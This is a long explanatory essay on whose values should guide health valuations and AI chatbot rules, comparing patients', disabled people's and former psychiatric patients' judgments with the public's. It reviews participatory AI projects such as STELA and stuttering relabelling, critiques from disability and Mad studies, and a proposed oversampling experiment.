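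*Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) combined 30 studies in which both patients and other people valued health states. The other people were mostly members of the public, but some were professionals or relatives. Patients gave higher values on average, by a fifth of a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Patients' average value minus other people's |
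|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valuing a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (not statistically significant) |

A gap of 0.05 means patients would give up about six months less of a ten-year life to be healthy. When they valued their own health, the gap was almost two and a half years, but only three comparisons support that figure. Peeters and Stiggelbout suggest that people may value a condition more highly once they have it, and call for further studies to test this. The patients may also have been less ill than the people in the descriptions.

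Other researchers have doubted that patients and the public value health states very differently. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, reached the conclusion stated in their title, but Peeters and Stiggelbout point out that the analysis covered only 11 studies and sometimes counted the same people more than once. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods caused most of the reported differences. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* mentions a review in which patients gave hypothetical conditions *lower* time trade-off values than the public did.

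Patients and the public therefore seem to agree fairly well when they judge a described condition, and to differ more when patients judge their own lives. Peeters and Stiggelbout left out studies of mental illness, so their figures don't show how psychiatric patients compare with the public.

### Whose values should a health service use?

Suppose the public values a year with a condition at 0.50 and patients value it at 0.74. A cure that gives someone ten healthy years instead of ten years with the condition is worth 5 QALYs on the public's values, but only 2.6 on the patients'. A treatment that keeps someone alive with the condition for ten more years is worth 5 QALYs on the public's values and 7.4 on the patients'. Using the patients' values makes curing people like them look less worthwhile and saving their lives look more worthwhile.

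In England and Wales, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the public's values when it advises on which treatments the health service should fund. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a new set of these values, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. The values are for health states described by a questionnaire, which covers five areas of health with five levels each and so has 3,125 possible combinations. In *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), interviewers asked a representative sample of the public to value 102 of these combinations, and researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

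Sweden's agency for drug and dental subsidies prefers that health conditions be valued by people who have them. In *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States* (2020), Burström, Teni and colleagues estimated values for health states from people's ratings of their own current health. A health service can therefore consult a broad sample of the public and still rely on experience, if it asks people about their own health instead of an illness they must imagine.

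In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) found 82 articles that argued for using either patients' values or the public's, and identified 16 arguments for patients' values and 19 for the public's. The main argument for patients is that they know what the condition is like. Supporters of the public's values reply that taxpayers bear the cost, that anyone may fall ill, and that patients have an interest in exaggerating how bad their condition is. Helgesson and colleagues answer the last point by noting that patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which weakens the case for curing them.

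They conclude, with reservations, that patients are the more accurate source. They also point out that the argument about taxpayers concerns who should make decisions, not what an illness is like. Taxpayers could decide how much to spend on treating blindness and still take blind people's word for how bad it is to be blind.

Patients' own ratings can also be hard to interpret. *Sensitivity and perspective in the valuation of health status* reports that dialysis patients' ratings of their own health didn't differ between four kinds of treatment, while values based on the general population did, in line with clinicians' impressions. The patients may have grown so used to their treatment that they no longer noticed its drawbacks, or the clinicians and the public may have worried about differences that hardly matter to someone living with them.

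### The disability paradox

In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and lasting disabilities, 54% said they had a good or excellent quality of life, although most outsiders would have expected a miserable one. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox.

People without a disability may misjudge what living with one is like. Many of the articles that Helgesson and colleagues reviewed describe healthy people who imagine the shock of becoming disabled and forget what would stay the same, such as friends, music and most kinds of work. Healthy people also underestimate how well people adapt. A cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up wheelchair sport, become good at it and enjoy it as much as he enjoyed cycling.

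Disabled people could themselves be mistaken about their quality of life. Some may have forgotten what full health was like, or have lowered their expectations so far that they are satisfied with very little. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Critics of patients' valuations often cite the "happy slave", whose contentment doesn't show that slavery is good for him. If a wheelchair user says she wouldn't want to walk, these critics may suspect that she has merely made peace with what she can't change.

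Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who is herself disabled, answers this objection in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that being physically disabled is a way of being different and doesn't in itself make someone worse off, though prejudice and badly designed buildings may. We distrust the happy slave's contentment because we have separate reasons to think that slavery harms him. But the two sides disagree about whether disability harms the wheelchair user, so critics who dismiss her preference as adaptive assume what they need to prove. By the same reasoning, a straight man could dismiss a gay man's happiness as a way of coping with not being straight. Barnes regards the habit of discounting disabled people's reports as an example of what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

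Her reply shows that adaptation alone is no reason to disbelieve someone, since people also adapt to marriage, parenthood and good fortune. It doesn't show that every report of contentment is accurate. It also doesn't cover psychiatric conditions, because the book is about physical disability. Anyone who believes disabled people when they say their lives are good should also believe those who say that constant pain has made theirs worse.

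A developer can at least check whether someone knows the alternatives. A deaf woman who has read about cochlear implants, met people who have them and turned one down has made an informed choice. But a man who can't speak and indicates that he is content to point at pictures may never have heard that speech devices exist.

In 2006, the psychologist Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people who had once had a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag) rated life with one lower than people who still had one. Former patients can compare life with and without a colostomy, but they have to rely on memory, while current patients are living only one of those lives now. Similarly, if a developer recruits former psychiatric patients, they may disagree with people who are on a ward now, and neither group is obviously the better authority.

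### Which questions can each group answer?

Suppose a man who was paralysed last week asks a chatbot whether his life will still be worth living. People who have been paralysed for years can tell a developer what the second year is like, which most annotators can't. Annotators who imagine only the loss might prefer a reply that shares his despair, and the model would learn to give that reply. But someone injured a month ago may be better at judging whether he would find a cheerful reply about wheelchair sport unbearable so soon after his injury.

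Neither can say how many people recover emotionally after such an injury. To find out, the developer needs a study that follows a large sample for years and includes people too unhappy to join a disability organisation. Everyone who pays for a health service or may need it has a claim to help decide how much it should spend on spinal injuries compared with cancer. But they will decide badly if they believe paralysis is much worse than it is.

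Different groups also know different things about when to send the police. Former patients are the best source on how a visit affects the person visited and which messages sound more dangerous than they are. Bereaved families may know of warnings that nobody acted on, and emergency services should know how often they arrive in time. Even if the developer believes all of them, it still has to choose between a rule that sends the police too often and one that sometimes sends them too late.

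## What have AI projects found when they sought such groups out?

In late 2022, Google DeepMind began one of the first projects to ask marginalised groups how a chatbot should behave. The project, *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and 9 Latina, Latino or Latinx people. The researchers chose these populations because of their history of marginalisation and because they could recruit from them. Because the sampling was purposive, the results can't show what share of women or African Americans hold any given view.

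Experts on hostile speech first listed stereotypes and insults aimed at each group. The researchers then used a language model to write conversations on these themes and chose six to ten for each session, leaving out any that were clearly harmless or toxic. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them and rated them again. In one conversation, the chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in the industry disqualified them from a scholarship for underprivileged students. A participant objected that such an answer could put someone off higher education.

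Two of the researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules. The team then compared them with the rules that developers had written for three models: Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, and some rules fell into more than one. These are six of the ten:

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
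| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble (assumes little, admits uncertainty) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Compared with the developers' rules, the participants' rules were much more often about impartiality and much less often about preventing harm. The conversations the participants saw may explain much of this difference. Because the researchers had left out plainly toxic replies, participants had little reason to ask for rules against them. The conversations also dealt with how a chatbot talks about particular groups, which tends to prompt rules about bias, while Llama 2's rules also cover weapons and self-harm. However, the moderators did ask participants in each group's first session what was missing,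 and the researchers added those themes to the second session.

The percentages also don't measure how much anyone cares about a category. A developer may write one rule against helping someone commit murder and think it matters more than ten rules about tone.

STELA had no comparison group from the general public, so it can't show whether marginalised people want different rules from other people or whether developers want different rules from everyone else. The second is plausible, since few people want a biased chatbot. Huang and colleagues consulted a representative sample for their public constitution, and those participants also stressed impartiality more than Anthropic had.

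### Differences between the four groups

All four of STELA's groups wanted the chatbot to give accurate answers with sources and to avoid repeating stereotypes or guessing things about the user. Only the Latina, Latino and Latinx group objected to the term "illegal aliens", and only the African American group said the chatbot shouldn't infer race from skin colour. The women's sessions produced four rules about being considerate, while the Latina, Latino and Latinx sessions produced none.

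Differences like the last one could easily arise by chance. Suppose that 1 in 20 people in every group would raise a certain problem. In a group of 12, the chance that at least one person raises it is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Two such groups would therefore differ about half the time on whether anyone raised it. The objection to "illegal aliens" is more convincing evidence of a difference between groups because Latino people have an obvious reason to notice the term first.

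### Labels that people who stutter would change

The clearest case of insiders correcting outsiders comes from recordings of stuttered speech. Sep-28k is a collection of about 28,000 three-second podcast clips, in which annotators who apparently didn't stutter marked repeated words, drawn-out sounds and other signs of stuttering. According to *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026), two researchers who stutter later checked 2,621 of the clips and changed more than a quarter of the labels. They had favoured clips on which the original annotators all agreed, so the annotators' agreement was a poor sign that their labels were right.

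The outsiders mostly erred by hearing stuttering where there was none. They marked 288 clips as containing drawn-out sounds that the researchers didn't count as stuttering, and missed 35 clips that the researchers did count. One of the two researchers said the outsiders had followed rigid rules, under which every "um" and pause counted as stuttering. He listens for strain in the voice and changes in breathing to tell whether someone is stuck on a word or just thinking.

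Tang and colleagues then wrote new labelling guidelines with eight people, seven of whom stutter. The eight included two people who work on AI, two speech therapists and four people who checked the labels on recordings of their own speech. Under the guidelines, annotators pay attention to breaths and pauses, which developers often cut from recordings before training a speech recogniser. Annotators put repeated sounds in brackets, so that software can either keep the stutter in a transcript or remove it. Most speech recognition software removes it without giving the speaker a choice, and some people who stutter would rather keep it.

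Nobody has an independent record of which sounds were stutters, so it's hard to say how many of the changed labels were improvements. One of the two researchers who relabelled the clips, Shaomei Wu, also co-wrote the later study, and the other took part in it. Even very experienced people disagreed. When the two speech therapists labelled the same recording, one marked a drawn-out "w" in "working" and the other marked nothing.

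The changed labels also concern only what happened in a recording. Someone who stutters may recognise a blocked word because she has felt one herself but, as with the police visits, that experience doesn't settle how a chatbot should behave.

### What happens when groups train separate models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, examined how differences between groups carry over into trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, balancing the sample as far as possible by gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

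Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, the gaps on the five-point scale would be smaller than 18% and 44%.

The researchers next trained separate copies of seven small models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on white and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Women's ratings produced less toxic models than men's, but how the researchers collected and combined the ratings made a bigger difference:

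| Change in the training data | Reduction in toxicity, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one | 4.4 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's verdict | 8.4 |

If two of three people call an answer harmless and the third calls it toxic, a majority vote discards the objection. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. So the benefit of keeping every rating came mostly from recording the objections, not from having more data. A developer that recruits extra disabled annotators and then takes majority votes could lose much of the information it paid for.

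Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the finished models and didn't ask members of each group which model they preferred. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But if it rates emotional awareness differently from the Black participants, a model that learned to match their ratings could still get a low score. The groups were also large, so the results don't show how much a model would change if its raters were deaf or had been psychiatric patients.

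### How far members of a group agree

Several of these projects measured how often people from the same group gave the same judgment. On the usual scales, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. They recruited through the researcher networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Of the 54 people who came forward, 21 finished the task. Each person judged 100 posts containing a slur against a group they belonged to. They said whether the slur was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first assuming that the post's author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

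In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to each mark the ableist sentences in a short story about a character with a disability like their own. Ableist sentences were those that treat disabled people as inferior or pitiable. The researchers generated the stories with GPT-4o and kept only those in which at least two of three disabled testers found ableism.

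| Project | Question | Agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and colleagues | Is this use of the slur derogatory? | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Chance and colleagues | Should a system report it, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| Smith and colleagues | Is this sentence ableist? | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| Ali and colleagues | Is this answer toxic? | 0.33 to 0.44 |

The projects used different statistics, so small gaps between the rows mean little. But all the figures are low, and some of the disagreement comes from the material. Chance and colleagues showed annotators each post without its author or the surrounding conversation. One annotator thought a post about a "lemonade moment" was about Beyoncé, while another could not understand it. In one of the stories about disability, a blind woman feels accomplished as the smell of her coffee fills the room. A third of a later panel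 thought this was ableist because it treats making coffee as an achievement.

One person's judgments can also be inconsistent. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, had nine annotators label sentences from Reddit for prejudice against autistic people. In a preliminary study, she also measured how consistently each annotator labelled, and took the results as a sign of how hard the task was. The annotators later met and simplified the labelling scheme.

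A group's average can still be informative when its members disagree. For the slur against Black people, Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the post's score from Perspective API, an automated tool that rates comments for abuse. The average gap was 0.42 when annotators supposed that the author was Black, but only 0.14 when they supposed otherwise. The tool was scoring Black people's posts roughly as if outsiders had written them. Only six people judged that slur, though, and all belonged to networks of AI researchers.

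When members of a group often disagree with each other, a single representative is nearly useless. Suppose that 60% of disabled people and 50% of other people would call a certain answer insulting. If a developer asks one person from each group, the two will agree half the time. In 30% of cases only the disabled person will object, and in 20% only the other person will. A developer needs hundreds of people to see a gap of this size, which is a reason to oversample a group instead of consulting one member.

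*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat a demographic label as a summary of what someone thinks. The researchers asked 30 crowdworkers to judge whether short texts were fair and to say which parts of their own identity mattered each time. They adjusted their recruitment to include a wider range of genders, ethnicities and abilities. The parts people named changed from one text to the next, so a fixed list of demographic traits would have missed these changes. This reflection led some people to change their view, and some found it emotionally demanding. A developer that asks for such reflection will learn more about why people object, but will no longer measure what they would have said without it.

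### When disabled readers compared people with GPT-4o

Smith and colleagues then tested whether disabled people's annotations were better than a language model's. They combined the first panel's annotations of each story into a single annotation and had GPT-4o annotate the same stories. A second panel of just over 100 disabled people rated both versions, believing that a machine had written both.

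The panel agreed with each version about 72% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's version, 23.4% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. People liked GPT-4o's plain wording and that its corrections matched its explanations. Those who preferred the human version found it warmer and closer to their own lives. Some complained that GPT-4o removed too much, including a character's deafness.

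This is weak evidence that a developer can save the cost of recruiting disabled people, because the "human" version was partly GPT-4o's work. The model drafted the combined explanations and corrections, and the researchers then edited the draft to restore the participants' words. The edited text read like the work of a committee. The researchers had also told the first panel to sound like a spellchecker and leave out personal examples, so people had to omit much of what only they could contribute.

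The task also favoured GPT-4o because disabled writers have published a lot about ableist language, and the model had probably learned from their work. GPT-4o might do worse on a problem that nobody has written about yet. The study had no panel of people without disabilities, so it can't show whether disabled annotators did better than ordinary crowdworkers would have.

### Asking before anyone has designed a system

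In all of these projects, the researchers chose the task before the participants arrived. Participants could say that a chatbot's reply was rude, but they had no obvious way to say that a chatbot was the wrong thing to build. Rizvi reviewed studies of robots for autistic people and found that most had left autistic people out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth hadn't sought their views at any stage. Earlier research had found that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, yet only 13.9% of the studies used such robots.

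*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) describes an attempt to ask people much earlier. The researchers recruited 13 women and non-binary people of colour in the Netherlands through community centres and word of mouth. The participants met in two groups, each for four weekly sessions of three to four hours, at a community centre in their own neighbourhood. In the first session they talked about their healthcare experiences, and nobody introduced AI. One woman said a doctor had dismissed her crying child because she had no appointment. Another doctor then sent the child to hospital for two weeks with a lung infection.

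In the second session, the participants wrote rules for healthcare, including that doctors should listen before prescribing painkillers. The researchers didn't ask until the third session whether AI should have any role and, if so, what it should be. One participant doubted that AI would understand her better than her doctor did. Others found AI hard to discuss because they knew little about it, but became more confident after hearing about a system that predicts heart disease. Many brought up a recent leak of cervical screening data.

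Five policy staff from the local council joined the last session to help write guidelines for AI in healthcare. The participants instead questioned them about why the health service was failing people, and the session produced no guidelines. Some of the council's staff were frustrated that the participants knew so little about AI.

The researchers consider the lack of guidelines a useful outcome because the session showed how far apart the two sides were. That may be true, but if failing to produce guidelines also counts as success, it's hard to see what would count as failure. They present the sessions as a worked example of their method and don't claim to have tested whether it works. The participants did ask for copies of their rules and wanted to submit them in a petition, so they evidently valued them.

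### Has any released system changed?

None of these projects reports a change to an AI system that the public uses. Ali's team trained research models, and the others produced rules, labels or guidelines. This is partly because most of the researchers work at universities and have no product to change. Google DeepMind does have products, but Bergman and colleagues didn't train a model on STELA's rules. They wrote that it remains to be seen whether such rules prevent harm better than developers' own.

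Anthropic used a principle on disability rights in Claude 3, a released model. The principle came from research with a sample matched to the population, so it isn't evidence that oversampling was necessary.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether oversampling makes a difference, a developer would have to give a representative panel and an oversampled panel the same task and compare the results. None of these studies did this. An experiment could go roughly as follows:

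1. Recruit 20 panels of 12 people. Ten panels match the population. In each of the other ten, half of the members come from a group chosen in advance, such as former psychiatric patients.
2. Give all the panels the same conversations, instructions and moderators, and let each panel suggest further cases.
3. Have people who don't know which panel made which comments turn them into rules.
4. Train two copies of the same model, one on the rules from each kind of panel.
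5. Ask new people, including former patients, to choose between the two copies' answers without knowing which is which. Use conversations that no panel has discussed.

Small panels of the same kind often raise different problems by chance, so comparing only two panels would show very little. Paying all 240 participants STELA's rate of $150 each would cost $36,000, which a large developer could easily afford. The developer would also have to decide beforehand how to combine the panels' comments, since giving small groups extra weight would be a second change, on top of the change in recruitment.

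The last step needs the most people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real preference for one copy, the developer needs about

number of judgments = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is how far the true share who prefer that copy is from half. If 60% of former patients prefer it, 196 independent judgments are enough, but if only 55% do, the developer needs 784. If 200 former patients each judge ten pairs of answers, with the same design effect of 3.7 as in the earlier example, their 2,000 judgments are worth about 540 independent ones, which is enough to detect a preference of 56%.

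If former patients prefer the copy based on the oversampled panels and other people notice no difference, the developer has good reason to use it. If other people think that copy is worse, the developer has to decide whose complaints matter more. If nobody can tell the copies apart, the extra recruitment may have produced nothing new, or the rules may have been too vague to change what the model does. Comparing the rules would help show which explanation is right.

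A developer could try the comparison first on existing data such as PRISM or Community Alignment, though neither project sought out rare groups. It should also train a third copy on rules that clinicians or a language model wrote without any panel. The disabled readers who preferred GPT-4o's annotations are a good reason to include this copy. If former patients like it as much as the copy based on the oversampled panels, the developer could get the same benefit without asking anyone to relive a stay on a psychiatric ward.

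## What do disability scholars and Mad studies object to?

Disabled people and former psychiatric patients have often been the subjects of other people's research, and some have written about how researchers treated them, much of it in the fields of disability studies and Mad studies. This writing deals mostly with hospitals, charities and universities, but many of its objections also apply to a developer that recruits 200 former patients to help decide how a chatbot should behave.

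### Two fields that disagree about impairment

Disability scholars often contrast the medical model, in which disability is a fault in a person's body or mind, with the social model, in which buildings, institutions and attitudes disable people. If steps keep a woman in a wheelchair out of a library, a supporter of the medical model will want to treat her legs, while a supporter of the social model will want to replace the steps.

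*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019), a report on a workshop for disability scholars and AI developers, describes both models. It adds that strict supporters of the social model can play down problems that a ramp does not relieve, such as chronic pain.

Mad studies grew out of groups that former patients formed in the early 1970s, such as the Mental Patients Association in Vancouver. The name dates from 2008, according to *The Consumer's Atlas to Mental Health*. Its scholars study psychiatry from the point of view of people who have experienced it as patients, and some of them proudly call themselves mad.

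The social model fits madness badly, as Gold and Rembis (2025) explain in *Introduction: Mad Methods, Methods of Madness*. Its supporters usually accept that the woman in the wheelchair has an impairment, but deny that it keeps her out of the library. People who hear voices, however, disagree about whether they have an impairment at all. Some accept a diagnosis, while others think psychiatrists have mistaken an unusual way of being for an illness. A developer that advertises for "people with mental disorders" has therefore already taken a side in that disagreement, and may put off the people who most disagree with psychiatry.

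### Who decides what is an edge case?

Engineers use "edge case" for a rare situation that a system may handle badly. Many disability scholars object to calling disabled people edge cases, because doing so treats nondisabled people as the standard. Lennard Davis, whom Whittaker and colleagues quote, wrote that "the problem is the way that normalcy is constructed".

Suppose a voice assistant treats three seconds of silence as the end of a question. It keeps cutting off a man who stutters, so the developer recruits him as an edge case and adds a special setting for slow speakers, which he has to find before he can use the assistant. The developer chose three seconds because it suited fluent speakers, and never considered letting everyone signal when they had finished.

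Ideas of what is normal also change. The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed homosexuality as a disorder from 1952 until 1973, when psychiatrists removed it after sustained protests by gay activists. If someone in 1965 had asked gay people how a machine should speak to patients like them, the answers might have made the machine more polite, but it would still have treated them as ill. Whittaker and colleagues fear that AI systems will make today's categories harder to change.

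A developer can reply that "rare" only describes how common something is. Calling left-handed people a minority doesn't imply that anything is wrong with them. A stress test also looks for faults in a rule, not in the person who reveals them. When the woman hiding from her brothers objected to "tell your family", the developer had to correct the rule.

This is a good answer if the developer is willing to change the rule for everyone, but not if it only adds exceptions, as it did for the man who stutters. Describing situations instead of people would also help. An engineer can tell what to fix from the phrase "a user whose family is dangerous", whereas "an extreme user" suggests that the user is the problem.

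### Taking people's stories

In June 2011 more than 200 people came to an event in Toronto about how mental health organisations use patients' personal stories. Costa, Voronka and colleagues (2012) explain in *Recovering our Stories* why they organised it. Hospitals and charities were asking patients to tell staff, donors and politicians how they had fallen ill and recovered. A speaker might get $20 and a couple of transit tokens. One man who expected a fee received a bag of cigarettes, chewing gum and peanuts.

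The organisers called such stories "patient porn", because the speaker reveals intimate details, the audience watches in comfort and the organisation raises money. Organisations preferred stories that credited medication or a particular service with saving someone's life. These stories left out poverty, discrimination and mistreatment. Organisations also tended to choose speakers who were fairly satisfied with their care.

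Academics can do something similar, as Russo and Beresford (2014) argue in *Between exclusion and colonisation*. One of their examples is Sue Estroff, who used her correspondence with a former patient as data. She published his letters and her interpretation of them, but not her letters to him. Russo and Beresford also describe a conference in Bristol on whose knowledge counts, where no speaker presented from direct experience of psychiatry. In the closing discussion, academics asked how they could help people who needed their concepts.

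Even a speaker who means to criticise psychiatry may not get the criticism across. Voronka, who helped organise the Toronto event, argues in *Storytelling beyond the psychiatric gaze* that audiences struggle to hear such stories in anything but psychiatric terms. Another organiser said that people often came up after a talk to praise the speaker's courage or suggest that the original diagnosis must have been wrong. If a woman describes how nurses held her down, admiring her resilience lets the audience avoid asking whether the nurses should have done it.

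A developer could easily repeat this pattern. It could interview a former patient about a police visit, reduce her account to one line in a list of rules, and announce that it had consulted people with lived experience. She couldn't find out whether the line matched what she meant, or whether anyone used it. Technology companies have done similar things before. According to Whittaker and colleagues, AT&T used deaf people in its publicity for inventions such as the sound spectrograph, but wasn't really committed to serving them.

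Costa and colleagues suspect that sensitive, self-critical researchers may be the biggest threat, because they are good at winning people's trust and getting their stories. This worry has probably become more serious since they wrote in 2012, because companies can now use chatbots to conduct friendly interviews with thousands of people.

But if developers stop asking, someone else will still write the rules. *The Absence of Psychiatric C/S/X Perspectives in Academic Discourse* links the lack of C/S/X people (consumers, survivors and ex-patients) in American universities to a more biomedical view of mental distress and more control by clinicians. Rules for chatbots could also become more biomedical and give clinicians more control. A former patient's story can also help others without giving her any power. If it stops a chatbot from sending the police to people who don't need them, those people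 benefit even if the company treated her badly.

Russo and Beresford accept some involvement by outsiders, and they praise academics who work with former patients instead of on them. They object to who controls the work, so a developer can't answer them by recruiting more people on the same terms.

### Is the problem stigma or diagnosis?

Russo (2023), in *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency*, thinks psychiatric diagnosis is itself a main reason why others can overrule what a patient says. When people disbelieve psychiatric patients, clinicians often blame the stigma of mental illness and recommend better listening, which Russo thinks understates psychiatry's responsibility.

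She writes that no replicable medical test confirms a psychiatric diagnosis, yet a diagnosis has great legal force. Doctors can't treat someone by force without one, though not every diagnosis allows them to. Some groups are far more exposed to this power than others. Hospitals in England detain Black people under the Mental Health Act at nearly five times the rate for white people. Doctors also place Black people under community treatment orders, which set conditions for living outside hospital, at more than ten times the rate for white people.

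These figures show why a more sympathetic doctor may not be enough, since a doctor can listen carefully to a patient and still detain her against her will. They don't show how much of the gap comes from diagnosis and how much from poverty, policing or a lack of earlier help.

Suppose a developer's rules tell a chatbot to be cautious about complaints of mistreatment from users who mention schizophrenia. The developer recruits 200 people with that diagnosis and asks them to choose between pairs of replies. They pick the warmer ones, so the chatbot's replies become warmer but still treat such complaints with doubt. The developer never asks the participants whether a diagnosis is a reason to doubt a complaint.

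Many patients would reject Russo's position because their diagnosis has helped them understand their lives or get treatment. Listeners should also sometimes doubt what a patient says. For example, a chatbot that accepted every claim would agree with a man in a psychotic episode who said his neighbours were poisoning his water. Wilde (2025), in *Excluding Experts in Inclusive Practice*, mostly defends the idea that patients can be experts through experience, but accepts that not believing them is sometimes sensible and may offend them without being unjust.

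A developer can address part of Russo's objection without settling whether psychiatry is right, by checking whether its chatbot uses a diagnosis in place of evidence. If a user with schizophrenia says that ward staff took her phone, her diagnosis is little reason to doubt her, since wards do take people's phones. The developer could give the chatbot the same complaint with and without the diagnosis and compare the replies. Former patients would be good at choosing the complaints, because they know which ordinary events sound like delusions.

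### Who can afford to take part?

The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a British mental health network, published *Can There Be a Lived Experience "Community"* (2025), a blog post by one of its members. The writer calls lived experience a form of "institutional currency", which people with time, money and security can exchange for a place on a panel, while those still struggling to survive can't. The writer adds that white, middle-class people dominate these panels, although Black people and migrants are more likely to be detained or medicated by force. The post gives no figures for who sits on such panels. Another member, who had spent 18 months in advocacy and research, complains in NSUN's *Lived Experience is Not Enough* that organisations use people like her to tick a box.

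Disclosing a condition can make it harder to get insurance, housing or work. Someone at the workshop that Whittaker and colleagues describe had been unable to buy life insurance because of an anxiety disorder. Costa and colleagues warn speakers that future landlords and employers may find their stories online. A retired professor can probably bear that risk, but a cleaner on a temporary contract may not be able to.

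Oversampling doesn't correct this kind of selection. Suppose half of all former patients have secure jobs and homes. If 40% of this group agree to take part in a project, but only 10% of the others do, 80% of the recruits will have secure jobs and homes. Recruiting 200 people instead of 20 doesn't change that percentage. The larger sample gives the developer a more precise estimate, but mainly of what secure people think.

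Crowdwork sites create further barriers. Whittaker and colleagues report that Mechanical Turk has rejected disabled workers who couldn't pass a CAPTCHA or who worked more slowly than average. Requesters also use speed to detect spammers, so they can mistake a careful worker who types with one finger for a spammer.

A developer can remove some of these obstacles by paying participants properly, letting them take part anonymously and giving them as much time as they need. It could also set separate targets for people in insecure housing or people who have been treated by force, instead of one target for all former patients. But people in the most insecure circumstances may still refuse, and they may have good reason to do so.

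### Communities that are tired of research

Researchers study some groups too often. Residents of Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in the south of Rotterdam, had taken part in studies and never seen the results. In *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues (2026) call this "drive-by" research, where researchers turn up, collect data and leave.

Their own project, from March 2024 to June 2025, was about AI and public safety. Local contacts warned them not to begin by asking for data, so they first picked up litter, walked with a neighbourhood watch group and baked cakes for local events. They then held workshops with 12 and 18 residents and students. Participants brought photographs of the area, and the researchers used an image generator to picture the neighbourhood as participants would like it to be.

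Residents said that litter and greenery made a big difference to how safe they felt, and the last workshop was about ways to reduce litter and improve greenery. Asking only about AI-powered cameras would have revealed what residents thought of the cameras, but not that they might prefer cleaner streets.

The researchers also found that residents cared little about being named as co-authors and more about a free lunch, practical help or some influence over council policy. Van Iersel and colleagues admit that giving something first can be a way to overcome people's resistance to research. Residents who receive these benefits may still have no say in what happens to their data.

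Oversampling adds to the burden because developers recruit more people from the same small group. Suppose a network of former patients has 500 members, and ten developers each want to question 200 of them. Each member would take part in four projects on average. If each developer needed only the 20 former patients in a proportional sample of 1,000 people, at most 200 members would have to take part.

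Van Iersel and colleagues argue that leaving such communities alone could continue the neglect they already suffer, while other people decide which technology to install in their streets. Developers could reduce the burden on these communities by sharing findings, if the participants agree, and by reading what a community has already published before asking it anything.

### Who could speak for such a varied group?

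About a billion people worldwide have a disability. Whittaker and colleagues point out that disability includes conditions as different as asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress, some of which come and go within a day. They doubt that adding a few categories to a dataset could represent this variety. People at their workshop knew of projects in which clickworkers had labelled others as disabled on little more than a hunch.

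Recruiting people by diagnosis avoids guesswork but carries over the biases of whoever made the diagnosis. Cynthia Bennett and Os Keyes, whom Whittaker and colleagues quote, raised this problem about software that diagnoses autism. If the software is trained on diagnosed children, and most of them are white boys, it may fail to recognise autism in other children. A developer that recruits only people with a formal diagnosis could miss the same groups.

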